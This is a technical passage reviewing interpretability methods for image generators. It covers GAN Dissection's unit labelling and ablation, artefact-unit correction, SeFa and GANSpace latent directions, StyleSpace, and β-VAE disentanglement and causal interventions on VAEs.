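The lack of noise creates a different problem for filled layers. Each transposed convolution doubles the resolution, so identical vectors in the 8 × 8 layer produce a pattern that repeats every 2 positions in the next layer, every 4 in the one after and every 8 pixels in the image. Away from the edges, the filled picture can only be an 8 × 8 pixel tile repeated exactly, so even an irregular texture such as fur would look regular. A fair test should therefore rely mainly on grids and painting. Blocks three positions wide would be sensible, because each pixel depends on at most 3 × 3 positions of the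 8 × 8 layer, so the centre of such a block would depend only on v.

Since a VAE has an encoder, the vectors can come from real photographs. A researcher could encode faces, take vectors from the decoder where it draws the mouth, and insert them where it draws the cheeks of other faces. The test needs two controls, one with vectors from other people's cheeks and one with random vectors that have the same means and correlations as real ones. People who don't know which vector produced which image would say whether they see a mouth on the cheek. The method works to the extent that mouth vectors produce more mouths there than the controls do.

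The researcher could also encode the painted image, decode it again and check whether the activations at the painted position have moved towards v. Gu and colleagues made a similar check on their altered images and found that the feature changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases for single-patch features and 87.0% for whole-image features. A failed check would be hard to interpret in a VAE, because the encoder may not recognise a mouth on a cheek even if the decoder drew one clearly.

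VAEs with several layers of latent variables would need a further control, which is to decode each vector with several random samples of the later variables. These variables enter the decoder partway through, as StyleGAN2's styles do, and using only their means could hide textures, as it did in Freund's model.

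## The case for labelling units and switching them on and off

A person has to recognise what each of Herdt and Maass's pictures shows. *GAN Dissection* uses a segmentation network for most of this recognition. The network marks which pixels of an image belong to a tree, a door or any other kind of object it has learned. The method generates ordinary images from random codes and compares where a unit is active with where the network finds each kind of object, so it doesn't need a special picture for each unit.

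The labelling step comes from research on classifiers. *Network Dissection* (2017), by several of the same researchers, labelled a classifier's units by comparing their activity with photographs in which people had marked objects, materials and other concepts. Labels on a generator's units have to be interpreted differently. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up that covers both kinds of network, Bau, Zhu and colleagues point out that a generator unit active where lamp shades appear can't be detecting them, because it is active before the image exists. At most, it helps to draw them. Its label is therefore a guess about its effects, which researchers can test by forcing the unit on or off.

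### Measuring overlap with objects

The experiments used Progressive GANs, generators that build an image through a long series of convolutional layers. A unit here is a channel. In layer 4 it has one value at each of 8 × 8 positions, and the finished image has 256 × 256 pixels. The program enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. If M is this mask and S is the segmenter's mask for one class of object, their intersection over union is

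IoU = E[ |M ∩ S| ] / E[ |M ∪ S| ]

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, the denominator counts the pixels in at least one, and E averages over random codes. Two masks of equal size that share half their area score one third. The unit takes the label of the class with the highest score.

The score depends on the threshold, because a low threshold marks nearly the whole image and a high one marks almost nothing. For each unit and class, *GAN Dissection* uses the threshold that maximises I/H, where I is the mutual information between the two masks (how much one reveals about the other) and H is their joint entropy (the total uncertainty about both). The researchers choose the threshold using separate images so that the choice doesn't inflate the final score.

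In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched dining tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In a generator of living rooms, one unit matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Of the 512 units in each layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables and 65 matched sofas.

Units in different layers match different things. In a living-room generator with 14 hidden convolutional layers, the first layer's units matched almost no objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. In a classifier, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found the most object units in the last convolutional layer. This difference makes sense because a generator outputs pixels, while a classifier outputs a decision about the scene.

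The number of labelled units also rises with image quality. It grew as training went on. When Progressive GAN's discriminator received statistics of a whole batch of images, the generated images became more realistic, and the number of different objects, parts and materials that units matched rose by more than 40%.

### How much a label means

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the labelling method as used on classifiers. The best examples reached an IoU of only about 0.3, and a unit needed just 0.04 to count as representing a concept.

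Low scores are partly due to the threshold. In the 2020 study, a unit's mask contains the top 1% of its values over all images, so it covers 1% of all pixels. If a class covers 10% of all pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely within that class still scores only 0.1.

*GAN Dissection* avoids this ceiling by adjusting the threshold, but its cut-offs are lenient enough for a meaningless unit to pass. When it compares generators, it counts a unit as matching a class if their masks have an IoU above 0.05 and agree on more than 75% of pixels. Suppose a class covers a tenth of the average image and a unit's mask covers a random tenth. The masks overlap on 1% of pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053, and they agree on 82% of pixels, so the unit passes both tests. The dining-table unit's IoU of 0.34 is much less likely to be due to chance, since a random mask could reach it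 only if tables covered at least a third of the average image.

A simple control would be to compare the unit's mask for one image with the segmentation of another. This would give the overlap expected by chance for each unit and account for objects that always appear in the same place, such as ceilings.

The same critique points out that overlap alone doesn't show whether the network uses a unit for the concept. The second stage of *GAN Dissection* tests this directly for generators.

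### Forcing units on and off

The researchers split the generator at the chosen layer. The earlier layers turn a code into activations r, and the later layers turn r into an image f(r). To ablate a set of units U, they set its activations to 0. To insert the set, they set each unit to a constant k, its average value at places where the object appears. All other units keep their values. The average causal effect of U on an object class c is

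δ = E[ s(x_on) ] − E[ s(x_off) ]

where x_on and x_off are the images with the units forced on and off, and s is the share of pixels that the segmenter assigns to c. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but 16% with the units on and 4% with them off. The difference is 12 percentage points. Dividing it by the usual 10% makes rare and common objects comparable and gives an effect of 1.2.

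Since objects tend to depend on several units, the researchers look for a whole set with a large effect. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try. They therefore give each unit a strength α between 0 and 1 and force it only partly:

r_off = (1 − α) · r

r_on = α · k + (1 − α) · r

Gradient descent then adjusts all the strengths at once to minimise

−δ(α) + λ‖α‖

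The penalty λ‖α‖ favours small sets. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has a strength of 1. For rare objects such as doors, most positions in an image are uninformative, so the researchers choose half of the training positions from places that already contain the object and half from places that would contain it if every unit were forced on. At the end, they keep the 20 largest strengths and set the rest to 0.

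Like feature visualisation, this search uses gradients, but it adjusts which units to force and leaves the codes unchanged. The codes still come from the prior, so any off-distribution activity must come from the forced values.

In a conference-room generator, ablating the right 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or less dense. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. *GAN Dissection* suggests that objects are hard to remove when the training scenes always include them, since conference rooms always have chairs and building codes require bedroom windows. Another possible explanation is that more than 20 units draw these objects. Ablating larger sets to find how many units must be removed before the chairs disappear would help decide between the two explanations.

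Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator, which removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers conclude that the generator had computed parts of the building that it didn't show. However, the later layers may have filled the gap only after the tree units were switched off, just as they would draw a wall anywhere else. Checking whether wall and window units were already active where the trees were drawn would settle this.

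### Artefact units

Some units are consistently active where images look wrong. To measure what happens when these units are ablated, *GAN Dissection* uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of realism. It passes generated and real images through a classifier called Inception and summarises each set of feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

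Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 when the means and covariances are equal, so lower is better. It describes sets of images, so it can't show whether a single image is flawed.

The researchers looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4. Within about ten minutes, they identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. Ablating these units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, versus 49.9% when random units were ablated.

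The researchers measured the starting value of 43.16 on 10,000 images that strongly activated the artefact units, so the drop shows how well the ablation repairs affected images, not how much it improves the generator's average output. This comparison doesn't support the claim in *GAN Dissection* that the edited network beats the best GANs of its time.

The same work describes an automatic way to find such units. For each unit, the program ranks 200,000 generated images by activation, keeps the top 10,000 and computes their FID against 50,000 real images. Half of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 picked by hand. Ablating the worst 20 reduced the FID to 27.6, almost as much as ablating the hand-picked units did, although this test used FID both to select the units and to evaluate the result.

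A unit with a high score doesn't necessarily cause flaws. The 10,000 images selected for a night-scene unit would all be night pictures, so they would differ from the full range of photographs no matter how well the generator drew them. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in a church generator whose top images looked natural even though its score was the fifth worst of 512.

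They instead treated flaws as another class of object to segment. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed, trained a classifier on them together with real photographs, and used a heatmap of its decisions to locate the flaw in each image. A unit's defect score d is the average IoU between its mask and these regions. Their fullest method corrects several layers in turn and weakens the chosen units instead of zeroing them:

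h ← λ(1 − d) · h

Here λ is 0.9 and d is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They tested all the methods on 1,000 flawed images from each of three Progressive GANs:

| FID of the images (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
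| Units with the highest defect scores ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Several layers corrected in turn | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing units by FID made the faces worse, while choosing them by the defect scores helped in all three cases. The number of units ablated may explain some of the damage. Tousi and colleagues' general setting is to ablate 20% of a layer's units, about 100 out of 512. If they used it for every method, they ablated five times as many units as *GAN Dissection* did. They also found that the FID rises steeply as more units are ablated, which would explain why random ablation did harm here but not in the earlier test.

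Human raters relabelled about half of the corrected images as normal. Tousi and colleagues don't report how many uncorrected images the raters would have relabelled, so some of the relabelled images may have been borderline to begin with. The correction also removed glasses from some faces whose only flaw was in the background, so the units involved, or the classifier that selected them, didn't separate flaws from ordinary objects.

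*An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* uses neither labels nor a second network. Its method is based on the observation that neurons in flawed regions are often active only for latent codes close to the current one. It varies one latent variable at a time by up to 30 in each direction and finds the point on each side where the neuron's activation changes sign. It then fits a parabola through these two points and the starting point, and averages the curvature over all latent variables. Neurons with a sharp peak are suspected of generating artifacts.

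Weakening the most suspect units raised a realism score for five of seven generators but lowered it for the church and bedroom Progressive GANs. In a StyleGAN2 trained on horses, the images that the method rated least suspect scored slightly lower than those it rated most suspect. A unit for a rare but good object would also be active only in a small region of the latent space, so the method could wrongly flag it.

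### What the segmenter can't name

*Network Dissection* acknowledged that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from the labelled data. A segmenter has the same limit, and the one in *GAN Dissection* can label 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.

The researchers measured the effect of this limit on the 512 units of one layer in a living-room generator. They showed each unit's top-activating images, with the active regions highlighted, to between five and nine people and asked for a description of a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. The segmenter gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters judged 149 of the labels accurate.

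The other 47 units got no confident label. One of them was consistently active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, and the segmenter has no class for these bars. They are visible in the unit's top-activating images, so looking at those images is still worthwhile alongside the automatic labels.

In the five cases where raters rejected the label, they had seen only 20 images, while the segmenter's label was based on 1,000. For example, the highlighted areas in one unit's top images were mostly sofas, but over the larger sample the unit was more often active on ceilings. The automatic label may be better here, since the strongest examples show only a small part of what a unit does.

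More than half of the units, 311 out of 512, had no description that people agreed on. They may be polysemantic, or they may respond to something that is hard to describe in a word or two. Either way, the 96% success rate applies only to units that were already easy to name.

The segmenter can also make mistakes on unrealistic images. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, it labelled some units as sky, ground or buildings. Most of these labels disappeared when the researchers excluded units with an FID of 55 or higher. Even on the kind of photographs it was trained for, the segmenter in the 2020 study reached an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so some good units probably score badly because of its errors.

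### Shared objects and vetoed doors

A unit's label doesn't show how much of the object depends on that unit. Bau and colleagues examined a unit labelled "window" in a kitchen generator. A threshold on its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but the generator often produced windows without activating it. Similarly, Tousi and colleagues could remove a flawed texture only after picking out 15 units by hand, because neither automatic method had found them all.

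Searching for sets of units partly solves this problem, and the sets can be small. *Generative Fields* (2025) found that edits to a face's pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on a few of the 4,928 style values that control the model's convolutional channels. But if switching off a set removes only half of the trees, the set doesn't fully explain how the generator draws trees.

The effect of switching on a set of units also depends on where in the image they are switched on. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at single positions in church scenes. On buildings, this produced doors whose size, material and orientation suited the wall. They repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images. Doors were easiest to add where there was already a window, and hardly any appeared in the sky or on trees.

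The researchers tracked the change through the later layers to see what happened to the missing doors. The change grew until layer 12, but much less near trees and sky than near buildings. They interpret this as later layers suppressing objects that don't fit the scene.

The generator may have learned that doors belong on buildings, but the inserted activations are also unusual. The door units have values typical of a door, while the other 492 units at that position still have values typical of sky. The later layers would almost never receive this combination in normal use, which alone could explain why they fail to draw a door.

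The painting method of Herdt and Maass could help separate these explanations, because it replaces all the channels at a position. A researcher could copy the complete activation vector of a real door into the sky. If a door appeared, the sky values in the other channels had been blocking it, and if none appeared, the surrounding positions must be responsible.

Zeroing a few units seems less likely to give the later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training, since ablating 20 random units left the FID unchanged. The damage Tousi and colleagues observed suggests that this doesn't hold for much larger sets of units.

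### Sparse dictionaries and VAE decoders

Single channels may also be the wrong things to label, which is why researchers have trained SAEs on diffusion models. No one appears to have published work that trains an SAE on the hidden layers of a GAN generator or an image VAE.

*CASL* (2026) is the closest method to *GAN Dissection*, with two similar stages but sparse features in place of channels. It trains an SAE on a diffusion model's denoiser and learns a linear map from the SAE's features to human-defined concepts. It then intervenes on the activations to check that each direction has the expected effect.

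Other work analyses only the latent codes, not the hidden layers. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on the latent codes of audio autoencoders and relates the features to pitch, loudness and timbre. *StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024) uses an ordinary autoencoder to map StyleGAN's w vectors into a space where single coordinates represent labelled attributes. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also builds its concepts on StyleGAN's latent codes.

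A GAN would be convenient for training an SAE because it can generate unlimited data. Layer 4 has 64 positions, so 200,000 generated images yield 12.8 million activation vectors. A researcher could compute an IoU for every SAE feature and ablate a feature by subtracting only its contribution from each vector, which leaves the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged. The researcher could then count how many features must be ablated to remove half of the trees and compare that number with the 20 channels that Bau and colleagues needed.

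*GAN Dissection* also suggests applying its method to VAEs, but no one seems to have published a segmentation-based dissection of a VAE decoder. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* does intervene on VAEs. It mentions an earlier study of how visual properties are organised across a VAE's layers, but that study only observed the network's responses. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* says generative models are harder to analyse than classifiers because they output a whole image instead of a single prediction and because the latent code is random. Neither difference should prevent dissection, since the segmenter converts the image into labels and the scores average over random codes.

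Blur is a more practical obstacle, because a segmenter trained on sharp photographs may misread a VAE's soft images as it misread the older GAN's bedrooms. At the labelling stage, a researcher could avoid the segmenter by encoding photographs in which people have already outlined the objects, recording the decoder's activations as it reconstructs them, and comparing each unit's mask with the outlines. The outlines would be wrong only where the reconstruction loses or moves an object. The intervention stage would still need a segmenter, or people, to judge the altered images, because nobody will have outlined a door that the decoder has just added.

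## The case for studying latent variables and directions instead of units

The convolutional decoder in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* has 224 hidden channels, but ten latent variables determine every image it produces. A researcher who wants to know what the model can vary could therefore interpret the ten variables instead of the channels. The prior also gives each variable a known range, whereas the researcher would have to measure the normal range of a hidden unit.

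Studying a latent variable only helps if it controls something a person can recognise, such as the colour of an object. Neither the ordinary VAE loss nor GAN training requires this. Researchers have therefore either changed the VAE's training so that its variables separate better, or searched a trained GAN for directions that control recognisable features.

### Latent traversals

A latent traversal changes one latent variable step by step and decodes the result each time. The researcher usually encodes an image, uses the encoder's means as the code, sets one variable to −3, −2 and so on up to 3, and puts the seven decoded images in a row. For ten variables, this requires 70 decoder passes and no gradients.

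The framework paper shows traversals for 3DShapes, a dataset of rendered scenes with an object, a wall and a floor. In one type of VAE, single rows each changed one property, either the hue of the object, wall or floor, the object's size, or the orientation. In a plain VAE, single rows often changed several of these properties. Researchers call the first kind of code disentangled and the second entangled.

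If the decoder ignores a variable, the traversal makes this obvious, because all seven images are identical.

A value between −3 and 3 is normal for any one latent variable, but it may be unusual in combination with the other values in the code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that penalties meant to separate the variables generally made codes sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated, but made the means of that distribution more correlated. If two means usually rise together, a traversal that raises only one of them produces a combination that was rare in the decoder's training.

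### Why a heavier KL term can separate factors

The best-known attempt to get one factor per variable is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the VAE loss by a number β, where β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), a larger β limits how much information the code can carry and pushes the encoder's distribution harder towards the prior, in which all variables are independent. The loss of information often makes reconstructions worse.

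A small calculation shows one way this can separate factors. Suppose the images show a dot, and the decoder needs the dot's position precisely but its brightness only roughly. The encoder stores position with a noise variance σ² of 0.01 and brightness with 0.25. If a variable's total variance over the dataset is 1, its average KL term is −½ log σ². This is 2.3 for position and 0.7 for brightness, for a total of 3.0.

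Now suppose the encoder mixes the two:

u₁ = (position + brightness) / √2

u₂ = (position − brightness) / √2

The decoder can recover the position as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, but the noise variance in the position is the average of the two variables' noise variances. The smallest KL term that keeps this average at 0.01 comes from giving u₁ and u₂ a noise variance of 0.01 each, which adds 2.3 per variable, or 4.6 in total. This is 1.6 more than for the code that keeps the factors separate, because the mixed code stores brightness more precisely than the decoder needs. With β = 4, the difference adds 6.4 to the loss, so training favours separate factors more strongly.

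However, the advantage disappears if both factors need the same precision. For horizontal and vertical position, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the KL term is 4.6 for both the mixed and unmixed codes. It therefore does not favour a variable for "left to right" over one for "lower left to upper right".

### What the impossibility result rules out

Locatello and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any prior over two or more independent variables, infinitely many invertible functions f turn a code z into another code f(z) with exactly the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. A rotation is enough for a standard normal prior, but the theorem also covers priors that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one.

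If a generative model makes images from z, a second model can make the same images from f(z) by first undoing f. Each image is equally likely under both models, so a method that learns only from images can't distinguish them, however much data it has. Its variables must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the models.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, adds that real data may have structure that leads some models to the disentangled solution. The dot is an example, because its two factors need different precision and the encoder adds independent noise to each variable. Such assumptions have to hold for both the model and the dataset, and the images alone aren't enough to confirm that they do.

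Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They used six variants of the VAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, and scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. The variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a bad setting outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

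They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term identified them consistently. When they changed only the random seed, the settings that had done best on one dataset and measure equalled or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

A traversal still shows what a variable does in that particular trained model, even if the variable is entangled. But the result undermines the expectation that the variable will represent only one thing, or that retraining with another seed would give the same variables. A researcher who looks at the traversals of twenty models and keeps the tidiest is supplying the missing supervision by eye, so readers need to know about the other nineteen.

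### Finding directions in a GAN

GAN training has no KL term to favour one set of axes over another, so a single latent variable rarely has an interpretable meaning. Researchers instead look for a direction n in the latent space and compare the generator's outputs G(z) and G(z + αn), where α is the step size. Radford and colleagues obtained one such direction, for glasses, by subtracting latent codes, but someone first had to find generated faces with and without glasses.

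SeFa, which Shen and Zhou introduced in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), needs no labels and no generated images. It uses only the weights of the generator's first layer. This layer computes y = Az + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector, so a step along n changes its output by

A(z + αn) + b − (Az + b) = αAn

The change is the same whatever code the step starts from. SeFa looks for the directions that produce the largest change, on the assumption that they also matter most for the image. It maximises ‖An‖² over all n of length 1. Setting the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

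AᵀA n = λn

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and each one's λ is the squared length of the change it causes. The eigenvector with the largest λ comes first, and each later one causes the largest change among all directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

For instance, suppose a layer with two inputs has the weights (3, 1) for its first unit and (1, 3) for its second. Then AᵀA has the eigenvalues 16 and 4. A step of length 1 changes the layer's output by 4 along (1, 1)/√2 and by 2 along (1, −1)/√2. To excite the first unit as much as possible, the step would have to follow that unit's own weights, (3, 1). SeFa depends on the same weights as a search for what excites each unit, but it uses the weights of all the units together.

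In a StyleGAN, A contains the weights that turn the vector w into styles. The researcher can include all layers, or just a few to look separately for directions that affect coarse structure and directions that affect colour or texture. A person then has to look at the edited images and name each direction.

A large change in the first layer doesn't necessarily produce a large change in the image, since later layers may suppress it. SeFa's directions are also always perpendicular, so if the true directions for age and glasses are 60 degrees apart, SeFa can't return both.

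GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) finds directions from samples. For a StyleGAN, it passes many random codes through the mapping network and computes the principal components of the resulting w vectors, the perpendicular directions along which those vectors vary most. GANSpace measures how much the w vectors vary along a direction, whereas SeFa measures how strongly the next layer responds to it.

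SeFa and GANSpace can rank directions differently. Suppose w has a standard deviation of 0.1 along direction a, and the weights multiply a step along a by 10. Along direction b, the standard deviation is 2 and the multiplier is 0.2. SeFa ranks a first and GANSpace ranks b first, but the typical effect on the styles is the product of the two numbers, 1.0 for a and 0.4 for b. The standard deviation also limits how far an edit should go. A step of 3 is 1.5 standard deviations along b but 30 along a, which is far off-distribution. A researcher who uses SeFa in W should therefore measure the standard deviation along each direction by sampling. This isn't necessary in the original space Z, where a standard normal prior has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

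### StyleSpace and the return of the unit

In *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman used the style values that the generator's layers compute from w as controls. Each value belongs to one channel. They looked for values that affect only one region of the image, such as the hair or the mouth, by computing how the pixels respond to a small change in each value. They report that single values often control one local attribute, and that these controls are better separated than directions in W or W+.

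In StyleGAN2, a style value multiplies the activations of its channel before the next convolution. Doubling it doubles the channel's activity everywhere, and setting it to zero switches the channel off, apart from a rescaling of the layer's output. Switching a channel off this way is almost the same as the ablation in *GAN Dissection*. A style value is therefore a latent variable that also controls how strongly a single unit is active.

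A style value can only amplify or weaken existing activity, so changing it can't add a door where the door channel is inactive, whereas forcing the unit on, as *GAN Dissection* does, sometimes can.

StyleSpace weakens the case for ignoring units, because the best-separated controls in StyleGAN2 turned out to be tied to single channels. A generator has thousands of these controls, so researchers need a way to search and label them, just as they do for hidden units.

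### Intervening on VAEs at four levels

Roy and colleagues designed their framework to find which parts of a VAE carry a factor, such as an object's colour, not only which latent variables correlate with it. The framework intervenes at four levels. The first changes one factor of the input image and records how the encoder responds. The second sweeps one latent variable from −3 to 3 and measures how the output changes. The third uses activation patching between two images, and the fourth uses causal mediation to estimate how much of a factor's effect passes through each layer.

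They trained six architectures on five image datasets with three seeds each, 90 runs in all. The second level gives causal effect strength, the average squared difference between the original reconstruction and the altered one. They measured disentanglement with DCI, a standard score for how the importance of each latent variable is spread over the factors. A variable that matters for only one factor scores 1, while one that matters equally for two of five factors scores 1 − log 2 / log 5, or 0.57.

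| Dataset | Factors | Effect, plain VAE | Effect, β-VAE | Effect, VQ-VAE | DCI, plain VAE | DCI, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 5 | 8.23 | 5.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 22.85 | 18.84 | 9.42 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 4.72 | 2.62 | 1.68 | No valid score | No valid score |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 15.86 | 14.85 | 2.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB (small greyscale objects) | 5 | 3.40 | 2.37 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

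On dSprites and 3DShapes, the β-VAE's variables were better separated, but they had weaker effects. The paper's correlations support this trade-off only for these two datasets, and each correlation compares at most five architectures, yet the conclusion presents it as holding for every dataset.

Roy and colleagues attribute the β-VAE's failures elsewhere to a lack of capacity. With β = 4, training shuts down some of the ten latent variables, which does no harm when there are few factors but leaves too little capacity for seven or ten. SmallNORB doesn't fit this explanation, because it has only five factors, as many as dSprites, and the β-VAE still did worse on it than the plain VAE.

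The effect score also depends on how much of the image a variable changes. A variable that tints the whole background alters many pixels and scores high, while one that closes a person's eyes alters few and scores low. The paper acknowledges that the score combines how strongly pixels change with how many of them change. To learn which variables matter to a person, researchers would still have to look at the traversals.

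The VQ-VAE shows a limit of the whole approach because its codes are discrete. The sweep changes a number continuously, but the result often snaps back to the codebook entry it started from. Roy and colleagues describe the measured effects as nearly zero on every dataset. That is accurate for dSprites, where the score is 2% of the plain VAE's, but not for 3DShapes, where it is 41%, or SmallNORB, where it is 54%. The sweep evidently crosses into other entries on some datasets, so the score partly reflects how far apart the entries lie. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping one codebook entry for another instead, which would measure the effect of a change the model can make.

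### From images to tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, the same researchers asked whether these findings carry over to tabular data, such as records of people's education and income. They trained five architectures on four tabular datasets and on dSprites, again with three seeds, for a total of 75 runs.

The paper's measure of circuit modularity is high when each latent variable responds to only one group of input features. According to the abstract, modularity is about 50% lower on tabular data, but the averages in the results are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites, a difference of 26%. The 50% figure fits the plain VAE and FactorVAE, a variant that penalises dependence between the latent variables, while the β-VAE was more modular on tables.

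Even the smaller difference is hard to interpret. When Roy and colleagues assigned the features to groups at random, average modularity fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score doesn't depend on what the groups mean. The only image dataset was dSprites, whose factors are independent by design, so the difference may be due more to whether the factors are independent or correlated than to whether the data are images or tables.

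The β-VAE's collapse on the tabular Adult Income dataset is clearer. Its average effect was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the plain VAE, so changing any latent variable did almost nothing. Its reconstruction error was about twice as high and nearly identical for all three seeds, as expected from a decoder that produces the same output for every record. Over all 75 runs, effect strength and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the model has learned little.

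### Does a sweep from −3 to 3 go too far?

The tabular study also changed how it measures effects, because a fixed sweep seemed to exaggerate them. The encoder's distribution over a latent variable for one image, called the posterior, may be very narrow. The study gives the example of a posterior variance of 0.01 and says the sweep then reaches values 300 standard deviations from the mean. The correct figure is 30, because the sweep reaches 3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Dividing by the variance instead would give 300.

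Thirty would still be extreme if the posterior for one image were the right yardstick. But the decoder has to handle codes from all images, and their means may differ widely. Roy and colleagues allow for this by scaling the sweep to an effective spread,

s = max( sd(μ), √exp( mean of log σ² ) )

where μ and σ² are the posterior mean and variance of the variable, and the standard deviation and the average run over the dataset. If the decoder responds linearly, the fixed sweep overstates the effect by a factor of 1/s. They say that s is commonly about 0.1 under a strong KL term, which would mean a tenfold overstatement.

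The KL term itself makes such a small value unlikely. Averaged over the dataset, its value for one variable is

KL = ½ ( E[μ²] + E[σ²] − 1 − E[log σ²] )

Suppose we multiply every μ and σ of this variable by a number c, and divide the decoder's first-layer weights for it by c. The decoder receives the same information and produces the same images, so the reconstruction error doesn't change. Writing V for E[μ²] + E[σ²], the KL term becomes

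KL(c) = ½ ( c²V − 1 − E[log σ²] − log c² )

Its derivative with respect to c² is ½(V − 1/c²), which is zero at c² = 1/V. At the end of successful training, no rescaling can lower the loss any further, so the best c must already be 1 and V must be 1. By the same reasoning, the means must average 0, since the decoder could absorb a shift too. E[μ²] is then the variance of the means, which gives

Var(μ) + E[σ²] = 1

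Asperti (2020), in *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders*, calls this relation the variance law and recommends it as a check that the KL term is working. A larger β doesn't change the law, because β multiplies every term in KL(c) equally. The law should also hold for FactorVAE, whose added penalty on dependence between variables stays the same when one of them is rescaled.

Suppose s is 0.1. The standard deviation of the means is then at most 0.1, so their variance is at most 0.01. The typical posterior variance is also at most 0.01. If it doesn't differ much between images, the two variances add up to at most 0.02, when they should add up to 1. To reach 1, at least one of them must be ½ or more, so s must be at least √½, or about 0.71. The fixed sweep then overstates the effect by a factor of at most 1.4, not 10.

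In the paper's example, a posterior variance of 0.01 leaves 0.99 for the variance of the means. The value 3 is 30 standard deviations from one image's mean, but only about three from the centre of the codes for all images. The decoder has received values in that region while reconstructing other images. The effective spread is 0.995, so even the corrected method would use almost the same sweep width.

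Measurements mostly agree with the law. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti and Trentin, 2020) reports sums between 0.92 and 1.01 during training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and between 0.62 and 1.02 for various models of CelebA. The paper interprets the low CelebA values as a sign that the KL term was too weak, whereas Roy and colleagues expect narrow spreads under the opposite condition. Even a sum of 0.62, if it applied to each variable, would limit the overstatement to a factor of 1.8.

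Each of these figures describes a whole model, so variables that the decoder ignores could hide a few very narrow ones. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the sum was 0.957, and Asperti and Trentin say that 17 of the 64 variables were active. If the other 47 each had a sum of exactly 1, the active ones would still average 0.84, far above 0.02.

They also found that posterior variances usually settle near 0 for variables that the decoder uses, so a narrow posterior is a normal sign of a useful variable. When a strong KL term shuts a variable down, its posterior becomes wide, with s close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect in the case it was meant to reveal.

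The value of s could be small if training stopped early, if an extra penalty on the weights prevented the rescaling, or if the posterior variance differed enormously between images. In the last case, a few tiny variances could pull s down because it uses the average of their logarithms. A table of the measured spreads would show whether any of this happened. Without one, there is little reason to distrust the framework paper's fixed sweeps on these grounds, and the β-VAE's collapse on Adult Income should appear with either method.

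### An effect without a mechanism

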